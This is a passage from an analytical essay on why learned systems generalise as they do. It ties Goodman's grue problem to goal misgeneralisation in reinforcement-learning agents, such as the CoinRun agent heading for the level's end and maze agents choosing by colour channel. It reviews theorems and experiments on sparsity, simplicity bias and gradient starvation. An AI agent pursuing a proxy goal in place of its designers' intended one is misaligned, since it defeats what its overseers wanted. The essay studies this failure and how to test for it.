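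John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that the structure of the world also supplies the dimensions of similarity. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a system have no effect far away. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but its effects on things outside the box depend almost entirely on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth conjectures that a wide range of learners will find such summaries, and that these summaries are roughly the concepts people already use.

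In later work with David Lorell, he gave conditions for a summary Λ of parts *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ to count as natural:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda)=\prod_{i}P(X_i\mid\Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_{-i})\approx 0 \;\text{ for every } i$$

The first condition is that, once we know Λ, the parts carry no further information about each other. In the second, *H* measures remaining uncertainty and *X*₋ᵢ means all the parts except the *i*th, so we can work out Λ even if any one part is missing. Temperature comes close to satisfying both conditions for distant regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it in almost any region, and once we know it, one region's molecules reveal almost nothing more about another's.

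This is probably the most promising version of the view for AI, because the conditions do not mention human language or evolution. Its prediction about networks is close to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large models converge on a shared picture of the world. But the summaries depend on which part of the world a learner sees. In the CoinRun training levels, a single variable, where the level ends, accounts for the positions of both the coin and the wall. An agent that tracked only this variable would do just as well in training, and it would have no separate notion of where the coin is. Even if the coin is a natural abstraction in a world where coins move around, the agent did not train in that world.

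### A theorem about sparse rules

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a result about when a learned rule will carry over to new conditions. They begin with a network that learns to distinguish cats from dogs using images in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then given an image where that pixel is yellow. Let *x* be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let *y* be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended rule outputs *x*. A rival rule outputs *x* ⊕ *y* ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1.

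The rules agree whenever the pixel is red, so they fit the training images equally well. When the pixel is yellow, the rival rule classifies every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat. A network could represent one rule almost as easily as the other. Nobody expects a real network to fail like this, but classical learning theory can't explain why networks don't, because the theory assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases.

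Aaronson and colleagues propose that learners should favour sparse rules, meaning ones that depend on few features. They model grue with two features: the time *t*, and *e*, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. A rule outputs 1 for green and 0 for blue. The normal rule and its grue-like rival are

$$f_{\text{green}}(t,e)=e, \qquad f_{\text{grue}}(t,e)=\begin{cases}e & \text{if } t<T\\ 1-e & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

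The first rule uses one feature and the second uses two, so a learner restricted to one feature can't choose the second. The sapphires matter because if the learner had seen only emeralds, "everything is green" would fit the data and use no features.

For the general theorem, suppose that inputs have *n* features and that the true rule *f* depends on at most *k* of them. Let Feat(*h*) be the set of features that a rule *h* depends on. Let *D* be the distribution of training inputs and *D*′ the distribution of test inputs, and write *D*_A for the joint distribution of the features in a set *A*. The learner sees *m* training examples, where

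$$m \;\ge\; C\,\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}_k)+k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

Here *C* is a constant, and ε and δ are the error rate and the risk of failure that one is willing to tolerate. VCdim(𝓗ₖ) measures how flexible rules on *k* features are. It is the largest number of inputs to which such rules can assign labels in every possible combination. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule *h* that uses at most *k* features and fits all the training examples satisfies

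$$\Pr_{x\sim D'}[h(x)=f(x)]\ge 1-\epsilon \quad\text{whenever}\quad D'_A=D_A,\;\; A=\mathrm{Feat}(h)\cup\mathrm{Feat}(f)$$

A sparse rule that fits enough training examples will rarely be wrong in new conditions, provided that the features used by either the learned rule or the true rule occur together in the same proportions as in training. All the other features can change completely, even if that means no test input could have occurred in training. The *k* log *n* term is there because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter, and it grows slowly with the number of features.

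Whether *h* and *f* agree on an input depends only on the features in *A*. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and testing, *h* and *f* disagree equally often in both. A classical theorem limits how often they disagree in training, so the same limit holds in testing, which completes the proof.

Including Feat(*h*) is important. Suppose the true rule is *x*₁, and *x*₂ is 0 throughout training. The learned rule might be *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂. If *x*₂ is always 1 in testing, this rule is wrong every time, even though the distribution of *x*₁ has not changed. So a designer needs to do more than keep the distribution of the intended features the same. They would also need to know which features the model uses, and they cannot learn that from the training score.

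Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with census data, training models to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000 and testing them on Texans. They varied how many of 711 input columns each model used. Accuracy in Texas rose from 81.7% with 8 columns to 86.8% with about 102, then fell to 77.3% with about 702. On Californians held out from training, the models using the most columns did about as well as the 102-column ones. This fits the idea that extra features can do harm that doesn't show up in tests on familiar data, though a model can also use too few features. Aaronson and colleagues note that they did not check the theorem's condition on the joint distribution, so the result shows only an association.

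### Applying the theorem to CoinRun

Aaronson and colleagues do not discuss CoinRun, and this application of their theorem is my own. The theorem covers rules that assign labels, so here each input is a moment of play, and its label is whether the agent gets the reward at that moment. Let *C* be 1 when the character is touching the coin, and *E* be 1 when it is at the end of the level. The true rule is *C*, but *C* and *E* always have the same value in the training levels, so the rule *E* fits perfectly too. Each rule uses one feature, so a preference for sparsity doesn't favour either.

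Moving the coin breaks the theorem's condition. The set *A* contains both *C* and *E*, and their joint distribution changes, as in this table of invented proportions:

| Touching the coin (*C*) | At the end (*E*) | Training levels | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1% |

Each feature still occurs in 1% of moments, but the two no longer occur together. The rule *E* is now wrong in 2% of cases, including every moment when the agent touches the coin. The theorem therefore gives no assurance that an agent trained on these levels has learned the intended goal. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version that allows the distributions to differ somewhat, but it doesn't help here, because it requires that anything common enough to matter in testing also occurred in training, and the agent was never at the end without the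 coin during training.

The theorem does apply to changes that keep *C* and *E* together, such as new backgrounds. With enough training examples, both rules should still work after such changes, which is consistent with an agent that plays ordinary levels well but has the wrong goal.

Sparsity may even favour the wrong goal. Suppose the rule outputs a direction of travel. An agent that goes for the coin has to use the coin's position, while one that always heads right needs no information about its destination. Both have to dodge monsters, so the agent that heads right uses fewer features overall. This would fit the test with the passable wall, where the agent kept going, but that result does not show that sparsity was the cause.

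### Who supplies the list of features?

Counting features requires already having a list of them. Aaronson and colleagues' first assumption is that information about the world comes through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels. They grant that under another parameterisation, *x* ⊕ *y* could be the natural rule and *x* the complicated one.

In the grue example, changing the list of features changes which rule is sparse. If we replace *e* with a new feature *e*′ that equals *e* before time *T* and 1 − *e* afterwards, the grue-like rule uses only *e*′, while the normal rule needs both *e*′ and *t*. The theorem is still true, but with *k* = 1 it no longer applies, because it assumes that the true rule is sparse. So we need to know that the true rule is sparse in the chosen vocabulary, and Goodman denied that any vocabulary has this kind of privilege.

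Aaronson and colleagues partly address the problem by counting dimensions instead of features. They consider rules of the form *f*(*x*) = *g*(*Wx*), where *W* is a matrix that reduces the *n* input numbers to *k* combinations of them. Rotating the axes changes which individual features a rule uses but leaves *k* the same. This makes sense for neural networks, whose first layer often mixes the inputs anyway. But their bound on the flexibility of such rules grows in proportion to *n* instead of log *n*, and they have to restrict *g* to keep the bound finite.

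But the change from *e* to *e*′ flips a value at a certain time, which is not a rotation or any other linear change. Under the new description, grue still depends on one dimension and green on two. Moving to subspaces answers the objection that the axes were arbitrary, but no matrix can undo the difference between a grue-speaker's vocabulary and ours.

### The dispute over universal induction

Perhaps a learner could avoid choosing a vocabulary by considering every possible rule. Ray Solomonoff proposed something like this in 1964. His method averages the predictions of all computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones:

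$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x), \qquad w_i = 2^{-\ell_i}$$

Here ν*ᵢ*(*x*) is the probability that program *i* gives to the data *x*, and *ℓᵢ* is the program's length in bits. A program's length depends on the programming language, but switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. Some researchers have therefore hoped that the method provides a neutral standard of simplicity.

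Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that it does not. For any given data, the choice of language can make an arbitrarily large difference, so some languages make grue simpler than green. No computer can run the method either. If a computer can run a predictor, it can also generate a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, and the predictor never learns this sequence. Any usable version of Solomonoff's method therefore lacks the universal success that made the method attractive. Sterkenburg adds that any usable predictor counts as an approximation to the method for some choice of language, so advice to approximate the method rules out very little.

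Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, defend the method, but they start from similar premises. They imagine an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, with three of its values known. As with Goodman's curves, the known values leave the others open. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, and for any other input, equal numbers of them give each possible output.

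Past success alone does not show that a learner will succeed on the next problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each earlier learning problem as a single data point, repeat the count, and find that, given the past problems, each possibility for the next one still occurs in equally many cases. This makes precise the objection to using the failure of old versions of "grue" as evidence against new ones. Evolution and computer programs alike need something that favours some continuations before any data arrive.

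They therefore give up on absolute simplicity and replace it with accessibility. A predictor is accessible if a short program can produce it using the information *q* that the learner already has, which they call its vantage point. Their main theorem compares Solomonoff's method from that vantage point, *M*^q, with any rival program *p*:

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\; MI^q(p:x)+\text{constant}$$

The left-hand side is how much worse *M*^q predicts the data *x* than the rival does, measured as the difference between their total negative log probabilities for *x*. On the right, *MI*^q(*p* : *x*) is the information about *x* that the rival's code contains and *q* does not. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code already contains a lot of this information.

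Neither side defends a neutral bias. Sterkenburg thinks that designers should examine the particular bias of each learning method, while Ebtekar and colleagues think that universal induction is still a useful ideal, which modern AI systems may roughly approximate. The theorem is a good reason to take the ideal seriously, but it has limited bearing on goal misgeneralisation because it concerns a predictor that sees the correct answer after every guess and can recover from a mistake, whereas the CoinRun agent had stopped learning before anyone moved the coin. Accessibility also depends on the learner, as Goodman would have expected. To someone with the game's source code, the coin may be a named object that is easy to specify, whereas an untrained network has only the pixels.

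### Real kinds and intended ones

Even if some similarities are more real than others, a designer may have had a different one in mind. The end of a CoinRun level is as real as the coin, is easy to identify, and predicted the reward perfectly in the training levels. An agent that heads for it has found a real regularity, but not the intended goal. A model can also find the intended feature without reliably pursuing it. The maze network represented the position of the cheese and still often moved away from it.

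In *Natural Kinds*, Hacking (2007) doubts that there is any useful class of natural kinds. He sides with Goodman and prefers to talk of "relevant kinds", partly because people reason about musical works and types of machinery just as they do about species. Even someone who accepts natural kinds can agree that many of the categories designers care about are relevant to somebody's purposes without being natural in Lewis's sense.

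Suppose someone trains a gardening robot to pull up weeds, and all the weeds in its training lawns are broad-leaved plants growing among grass. The robot might learn to pull up broad-leaved plants. "Broad-leaved plant" is a much better botanical category than "weed", which just means a plant the gardener doesn't want. But in a vegetable garden, the robot would pull up the lettuces and leave the grass. A learner with a stronger preference for natural kinds would be more likely to make this mistake.

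## The view that the learner's construction decides what counts as similar

On the third view, whether the gardening robot groups plants by leaf shape, colour or something else depends on how its designers built it. The parts that matter are the architecture (how the network's layers and connections are arranged), the input encoding (how the camera's picture is turned into a list of numbers) and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights during training).

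The best argument for this view starts from Goodman's point that the training data alone cannot single out one rule. Yet which of the fitting rules a network learns is not random, and networks built in the same way tend to learn similar ones. The learner itself must therefore favour some rules over others.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) quantified this argument in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They trained small networks on rules that take seven binary digits and output one. Each network was given the right answers for 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves 2⁶⁴ rules, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit those answers perfectly. A learner that picked one of these rules at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did much better than chance when the true rule was simple.

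The bias toward simple rules was present before any training. Mingard and colleagues gave a network random weights 100 million times and counted how often it computed each rule. Rules whose outputs compressed well came up far more often than complicated ones. The researchers then weakened this bias by raising the spread of the starting weights from 1 to 8. The altered networks still fitted the training data perfectly but made many more mistakes on simple targets.

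This is strong evidence that construction matters, because the data stayed the same and only the learner changed. But the world matters too, because a bias towards simple rules helps only when the true rule is simple. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets, and neither would beat a random choice when averaged over all possible targets.

### Kernels

For some learners, the third view is true by definition. A kernel is a function *k*(*x*, *x*′) that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts the output for a new input *x* by comparing it with every training input *xᵢ*:

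$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

Training sets the numbers *aᵢ* so that the predictions match the training labels. Training examples that score high against *x* have a large effect on its prediction, and those that score zero have none. Someone has to choose the kernel before training, and that choice fixes how similar every pair of inputs is, including inputs nobody has collected yet.

Nobody writes down a kernel when building a neural network, but one can be calculated from the way it learns. Let θ stand for all the network's parameters (its weights and similar adjustable numbers). The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the output for *x* would change if each parameter increased slightly. When the network trains on example *xᵢ*, the optimiser moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, which measures the error. The step, and its approximate effect on the output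 for some other input *x*, are

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\ell_i'\,\nabla f(x_i), \qquad \Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\,\ell_i'\;\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x_i)$$

Here η is the size of the step and *ℓᵢ*′ is how quickly the loss on example *i* changes with the network's output. The product of the two gradients is the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar, in this sense, to the extent that their gradients align. Training on one input also changes the output for the other if the same parameters raise both outputs, but not, at least for that step, if the gradients are perpendicular.

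Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that this kernel stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. If such a network starts with an output of zero and is trained to minimise squared error, it ends up making exactly the same predictions as a kernel method. The similarities it uses are then settled before it sees any data. They also meet the demand that Goodman's arguments led to, because they can be calculated without first observing the trained network's behaviour.

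Real networks have finite width, and the approximation is good only when they are wide enough. In networks that learn features, the gradients change as the parameters move, so the kernel changes during training. Two networks that start out identical, one trained to name colours and the other to name shapes, will generally finish with different kernels. The initial kernel is therefore a reliable guide only to the early steps of training, and what the network ends up treating as similar depends on its data as well as its construction.

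### Changing the scale of an input

An invented example shows how much can depend on the encoding alone. Suppose every object has a colour *c*, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and a shape *s*, which is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Colour and shape always agree in training, where every object is either a red circle labelled +1 or a blue square labelled −1. The learner receives each object as a pair of numbers, (*a·c*, *b·s*), where *a* and *b* are positive scales chosen by the encoding's designer.

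The learner is linear, so it multiplies the two numbers by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. It fits the training data perfectly whenever *aw*₁ + *bw*₂ = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, including one that uses only colour and one that uses only shape.

Gradient descent, the standard optimiser, picks one of them. Each of its steps adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. Both training inputs lie on the line through (*a*, *b*), so if the weights start at zero, they never leave that line. The only perfect fit on the line is also the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Its output for a red square, (*a*, −*b*), follows directly:

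$$(w_1,w_2)=\frac{(a,b)}{a^2+b^2}, \qquad f(a,-b)=\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the output is 0.6, so the learner groups the red square with the red circles. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the output is −0.6, so the learner groups the red square with the blue squares. If the scales are equal, the output is 0, and the learner places it in neither group. Yet one can recover the colour and shape of every object from any of these encodings, so all the training sets carry the same information.

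The kernel gives the same result. The gradient of a linear learner's output with respect to its parameters is its input, so the kernel multiplies the two inputs number by number and adds the products. Its value is *a*² − *b*² for the red square and the red circle, and *a*² + *b*² for the red circle and itself. The squared scales act as the weights that Tversky's formula leaves unspecified.

An encoding can also contain a grue-like feature. A network whose only input was *e*′, the emerald feature whose values swap at time *T*, would learn to call emeralds green and then start calling them blue. Supporters of the third view can accept this, because they only need a particular learner's inputs to make either "green" or "grue" easier to use, and don't need "green" to be better in general.

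### Scale and simplicity in trained networks

The example leaves out noise and hidden layers, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) added in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Availability is a form of salience, or how readily a learner picks up a feature regardless of how well it predicts the label or reward.

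In one experiment, researchers built inputs of 100 numbers that mixed two features, a "core" feature and a "shortcut", and multiplied the shortcut by different amounts. The core feature indicated the right class in 90% of cases. When the shortcut was equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever feature had the larger scale. When the shortcut was right in only 85% of cases but was 64 times larger, the networks still relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias toward the larger feature was stronger in deeper networks.

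Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, unlike in the colour-and-shape example, because the training data included correct labels for cases where the features conflicted. Each of Hermann and colleagues' features was wrong about some examples, and not always the same ones. The best linear fit to such data is unique, and a smaller weight cancels out a feature's larger scale. Scale therefore affects what a linear learner does only where the data leave the answer open. Networks with a hidden layer were biased by scale even with these conflicts in the data.

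Hermann and colleagues also prove that wide linear networks are unbiased towards availability, but they prove this only for bias averaged over the training distribution, with so little noise that features almost never conflict. When two equally predictive features do conflict, the function they derive gives exactly (*a*² − *b*²)/(*a*² + *b*²), as in the example above.

In pictures, scale corresponds to object size, since a larger object covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard vision network, to classify images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive.

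A feature can also be hard to use because a complicated rule connects it to the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave networks 50 numbers per example. A single cut-off on one of these numbers separated the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cut-offs. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to classify every example correctly.

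To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of the numbers between examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all of the complex features at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. When the simple feature was missing, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

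The networks preferred the simple feature even when using it made them less accurate. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made that feature noisy, so that it could be right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature (now with seven bands) was still always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. This tendency to use the simplest feature and neglect the rest is called simplicity bias. It helped Mingard and colleagues' networks find simple rules, but in this experiment it kept the networks from finding a more accurate rule.

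### Does architecture matter?

If architecture fixes similarity, different architectures should often prefer different features. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) found surprisingly little sign of this. They trained three kinds of network on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same label. One class might contain only small red squares. They then tested the networks on objects that combined the features in new ways.

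All three networks overwhelmingly preferred colour. A plain network and a vision transformer (a more recent design that compares patches of the image) followed colour so closely that they sorted by any other feature with an accuracy of one in three, the rate expected by chance with three classes. The third, a ResNet, made slight use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The order was consistent across ten runs with different starting weights.

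Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on the features rather than on the architecture. This counts against a version of the third view that is only about architecture, but all three networks received pixels and learned by some form of gradient descent. Changing an object's colour alters every pixel in it, whereas turning it slightly alters only those near its edge, so the encoding may have made colour easy for all three. The experiment didn't vary the encoding, so it can't separate this explanation from one about the features themselves.

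Another test suggests that colour is hard to avoid because many more settings of the weights lead to it than to any other feature. Scimeca and colleagues first trained networks to classify by shape, size or orientation, using images where only that feature indicated the label. They then disturbed the weights and retrained the networks on the ambiguous images. After small disturbances, the networks tended to keep their old preference, but after larger ones they drifted towards colour. Networks that started out using colour kept using it even after large disturbances.

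### Why the losing feature stays unlearned

A network that has learned one good feature doesn't go on to learn the others, partly because success with the first removes the pressure to learn a second. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of it for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

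Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1 and the network's output is *ŷ*. The loss on this example, and the strength with which the example pushes on the output, are

$$\ell=\log\!\left(1+e^{-y\hat y}\right), \qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{d\hat y}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y\hat y}}$$

At the start, when the output is 0, the push is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised *yŷ* to 5, the push is about 0.007, roughly 75 times weaker. A feature in the same example that is learned more slowly then gets almost no training signal, even though it would have been just as useful.

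Pezeshki and colleagues define the strength of a feature from the network's gradients before training. They prove that for two features whose learning interacts, increasing the strength of the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a very wide network and only two classes, but their experiments also cover cases outside those assumptions.

In one experiment, a network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that read every digit correctly would score 75%. Each digit was also coloured red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training cases but only 10% of the test cases. An ordinary network relied on the colour and scored 23.7% on the test. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming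 too confident from colour alone. Accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

This is one of the clearest results in favour of the third view, because changing one term in the loss largely reversed which feature the model relied on. But the experimenters tuned the penalty using the test cases, where colour is misleading. The result therefore shows that the loss can change what a model treats as similar, but not that a designer who had never seen such cases would know how to choose the loss.

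### The data still matter

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that, even for a fixed kernel, which features dominate also depends on the training distribution. The kernel and the distribution together determine a set of patterns, called eigenfunctions, that a very wide network learns separately. The unlearned part of a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks over time *t* in proportion to e^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

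Lim and colleagues consider a linear network and data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds photographed over water and waterbirds photographed over land. In the simplest case, where the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the size of the weight that the trained network gives to cluster *k* is

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\,m_k}{V+\pi_k\,m_k^2}$$

where *πₖ* is the cluster's share of the data, *mₖ* is the distance of its centre from zero, and *V* is the average spread within clusters. As an invented example, let *V* and every *mₖ* equal 1. A cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and a cluster with 5% gets 0.05. If the spread is close to zero, both get a weight of about 1. So the kernel is the same in each case, but common combinations influence the network more than rare ones when the data are spread out.

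Experiments on networks with hidden layers gave similar results. In bird photographs where 95% of waterbirds appeared over water, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues centred on the background. Lim and colleagues also find that shortcuts can still dominate under a penalty like the one Pezeshki and colleagues used as a remedy.

### Rules and exemplars

Learners also differ in how many features they use. Psychologists distinguish people who classify by a rule, using the one feature that suffices, from people who classify by exemplars, comparing a new case with remembered ones on every feature. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) turned this distinction into a test for machines.

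Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple diamond called a "fep", and must then name a green circle. A rule-follower and an exemplar learner should both say "dax", because only colour has distinguished the two labels. If the training examples also include a purple circle called a "fep", a rule-follower still says "dax", since colour still explains every label. An exemplar learner is less likely to, because the green circle has the colour of the dax but the shape of one of the feps. The drop in accuracy caused by the extra example measures how much a learner relies on exemplars.

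In a simple two-dimensional version of the task, the drop was zero for a linear classifier and large for a kernel method whose similarity falls off with distance. Neural networks fell in between, and larger ones tended to behave more like the kernel method. In a test on film reviews, a network classified each review as positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was the word "film". When no training review contained the word, the network scored 84% on test reviews that did. When the training data also included reviews with "film", all with the opposite sentiment to the test reviews, it scored 30.1%.

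The extra reviews were correctly labelled, and the network could have classified them without changing its rule. They made the network worse because it treated a shared word as a relevant similarity. This was partly due to salience, since the network found "film" easier to learn than sentiment. But in tests on photographs of faces, Dasgupta and colleagues estimated that networks would show a drop even when neither feature was easier to learn.

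These results are compatible with those of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, whose networks ignored 49 useful features, if networks learn easy features whether or not those features are necessary, and leave out hard ones once the easy ones have reduced the loss. This makes it hard to apply Aaronson and colleagues' theorem to networks, because the theorem concerns learners that find a rule with few features, and simplicity bias does not guarantee that a network will find one.

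Whether a learner relies on rules or exemplars also depends on its construction. In the colour-and-shape example with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the smallest-norm fit used both features and gave the red square 0.6. If the learner instead minimises the sum of the absolute sizes of its weights, the best fit is *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 0, which ignores shape and gives the red square 1. Dasgupta and colleagues found the same effect in a linear classifier to which they had added a feature combining the two dimensions. Penalising the absolute sizes of the weights made the classifier follow a rule, whereas penalising their squares only reduced its use of exemplars.

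### Measuring simplicity beforehand

If "simple" and "available" are just names for whichever feature the model came to rely on, these findings are circular in the way Goodman warned about. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work for lacking a general and rigorous definition of a feature, and so relying on partly artificial datasets where features are easier to define.

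Several of the studies escape the objection. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues counted the cut-offs each feature needed when they built their data. Hermann and colleagues set the scales in advance, and Mingard and colleagues measured their networks' inductive biases before training. Pezeshki and colleagues also defined strength before training, but their definition applies to mathematical directions in the network's gradients, and these directions need not match anything a person would call colour or shape.

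Scimeca and colleagues proposed their explanation after seeing which features networks preferred, but they measured simplicity separately. For each feature, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn to sort the training images by that feature with under 1% error. Colour required about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000, which matches the order of the ResNet's preferences. The ranking could have come out differently, so the match gives their explanation some support, although it covers only four features in one dataset.

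The objection is stronger for natural images, where nobody sets the availability of a feature. Hermann and colleagues found that networks trained to classify birds relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and inferred that the background was more available. That inference alone would be circular, but they also shrank the background and removed its colour, and both changes made the networks better at classifying birds whose background was misleading. Lim and colleagues' measure, which compares labels with the kernel's leading patterns, is another way to assess availability without counting a network's mistakes.

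For CoinRun, the explanation is still mostly a guess. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post, suggests that the agent learned to go to the end because this goal takes fewer parameters to encode than getting the coin, so more settings of the weights would produce it. The post reports no experiments, and its estimates of simplicity are based on short English descriptions of the goals, which may be a poor guide to what is simple for a network that receives pixels. A better test, based on Scimeca and colleagues' method, would be to train smaller and smaller networks on levels with the coin in random places, do the same on levels that reward only reaching the end, and compare the smallest network that succeeds at each. If reaching the end needed just as many parameters, simplicity in this sense would not explain why the agent ran past the coin.

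## Do reward and training data settle which feature an agent follows?

The CoinRun agent's two candidate goals were an object and a place, which are hard to compare. Langosco and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which the candidates were the colour and shape of a single object. They trained an agent in randomly generated mazes and rewarded it only for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line's position changed from maze to maze, so the agent had to find it by its appearance. They then replaced the line with two new objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line.

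The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 test runs, leaving out those where it had to cross the red line to get there. The reward can't explain this, because "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" earned the same reward in every training maze.

Whether the result counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on what the designer wanted, and Langosco and colleagues say it does if the agent's job was to collect lines. Nobody had specified which feature mattered, so on Goodman's view neither new object was more similar to the one used in training. Yet the agent chose the object with the matching colour far more often, so something made colour count for more. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and here it determines the network's starting weights and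 its training levels. Consistency across seeds would suggest that this kind of network favours colour, as the third view predicts.

### The same training with a hundred seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the original test. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the red line in about half and the yellow gem in about 20%. Some of the agent's apparent preference for yellow may therefore have come from levels where the red line was invisible.

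Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze, five squares by five, in which both objects were always visible and the agent could always reach one without crossing the other. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In the main experiment, 100 agents that differed only in their random seed learned to reach a yellow line, and each then played the same 1,000 new levels. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96, so trained behaviour was easy to distinguish from random movement. Agents stepped on an object they could not see about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

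Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference, so the original result held up. But when the researchers changed the line from red to green, many agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost much of their ability to navigate. If the agents had learned to go to yellow things, changing the line from red to another non-yellow colour should not have mattered.

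The explanation Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose is that the agents were not detecting yellow at all. A computer stores a colour as three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and a network receives these as three separate channels. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel alone or the green channel alone. On a black background, the choice of channel determines which test objects the agent can detect:

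| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Detects both | Detects only the gem | Detects only the red line |
| Green | Detects only the gem | Detects both | Detects only the green line |

An agent that seems to prefer colour to shape may be unable to detect the object it ignores. When both objects appear in the colour channel it relies on, it can choose the line by its shape.

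To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. These agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many showed no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. The explanation also predicts that agents which choose the green line over the red line will choose the yellow gem over the red line. In a regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). This is good evidence for the explanation, but much of the variation remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it must have responded to shape as well.

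Testing on black backgrounds also helps to explain why the original test looked so consistent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that the maze's usual background textures, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels, pushed agents towards one channel. Without those textures, the red-line and green-line tests gave much more similar results.

The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The goal appeared in only one colour channel, so they expected no misgeneralisation. Yet when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to the line and half to the gem. The researchers can't explain this result. One possibility is that the network treats a yellow line as a red line plus a green signal that never accompanied the goal in training. Its response to that signal could depend largely on its random starting weights, so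 the green could attract some agents and repel others.

Training more agents revealed stranger behaviour, which a study of ten agents would probably have missed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which shows up in all three colour channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were of a single pure colour.

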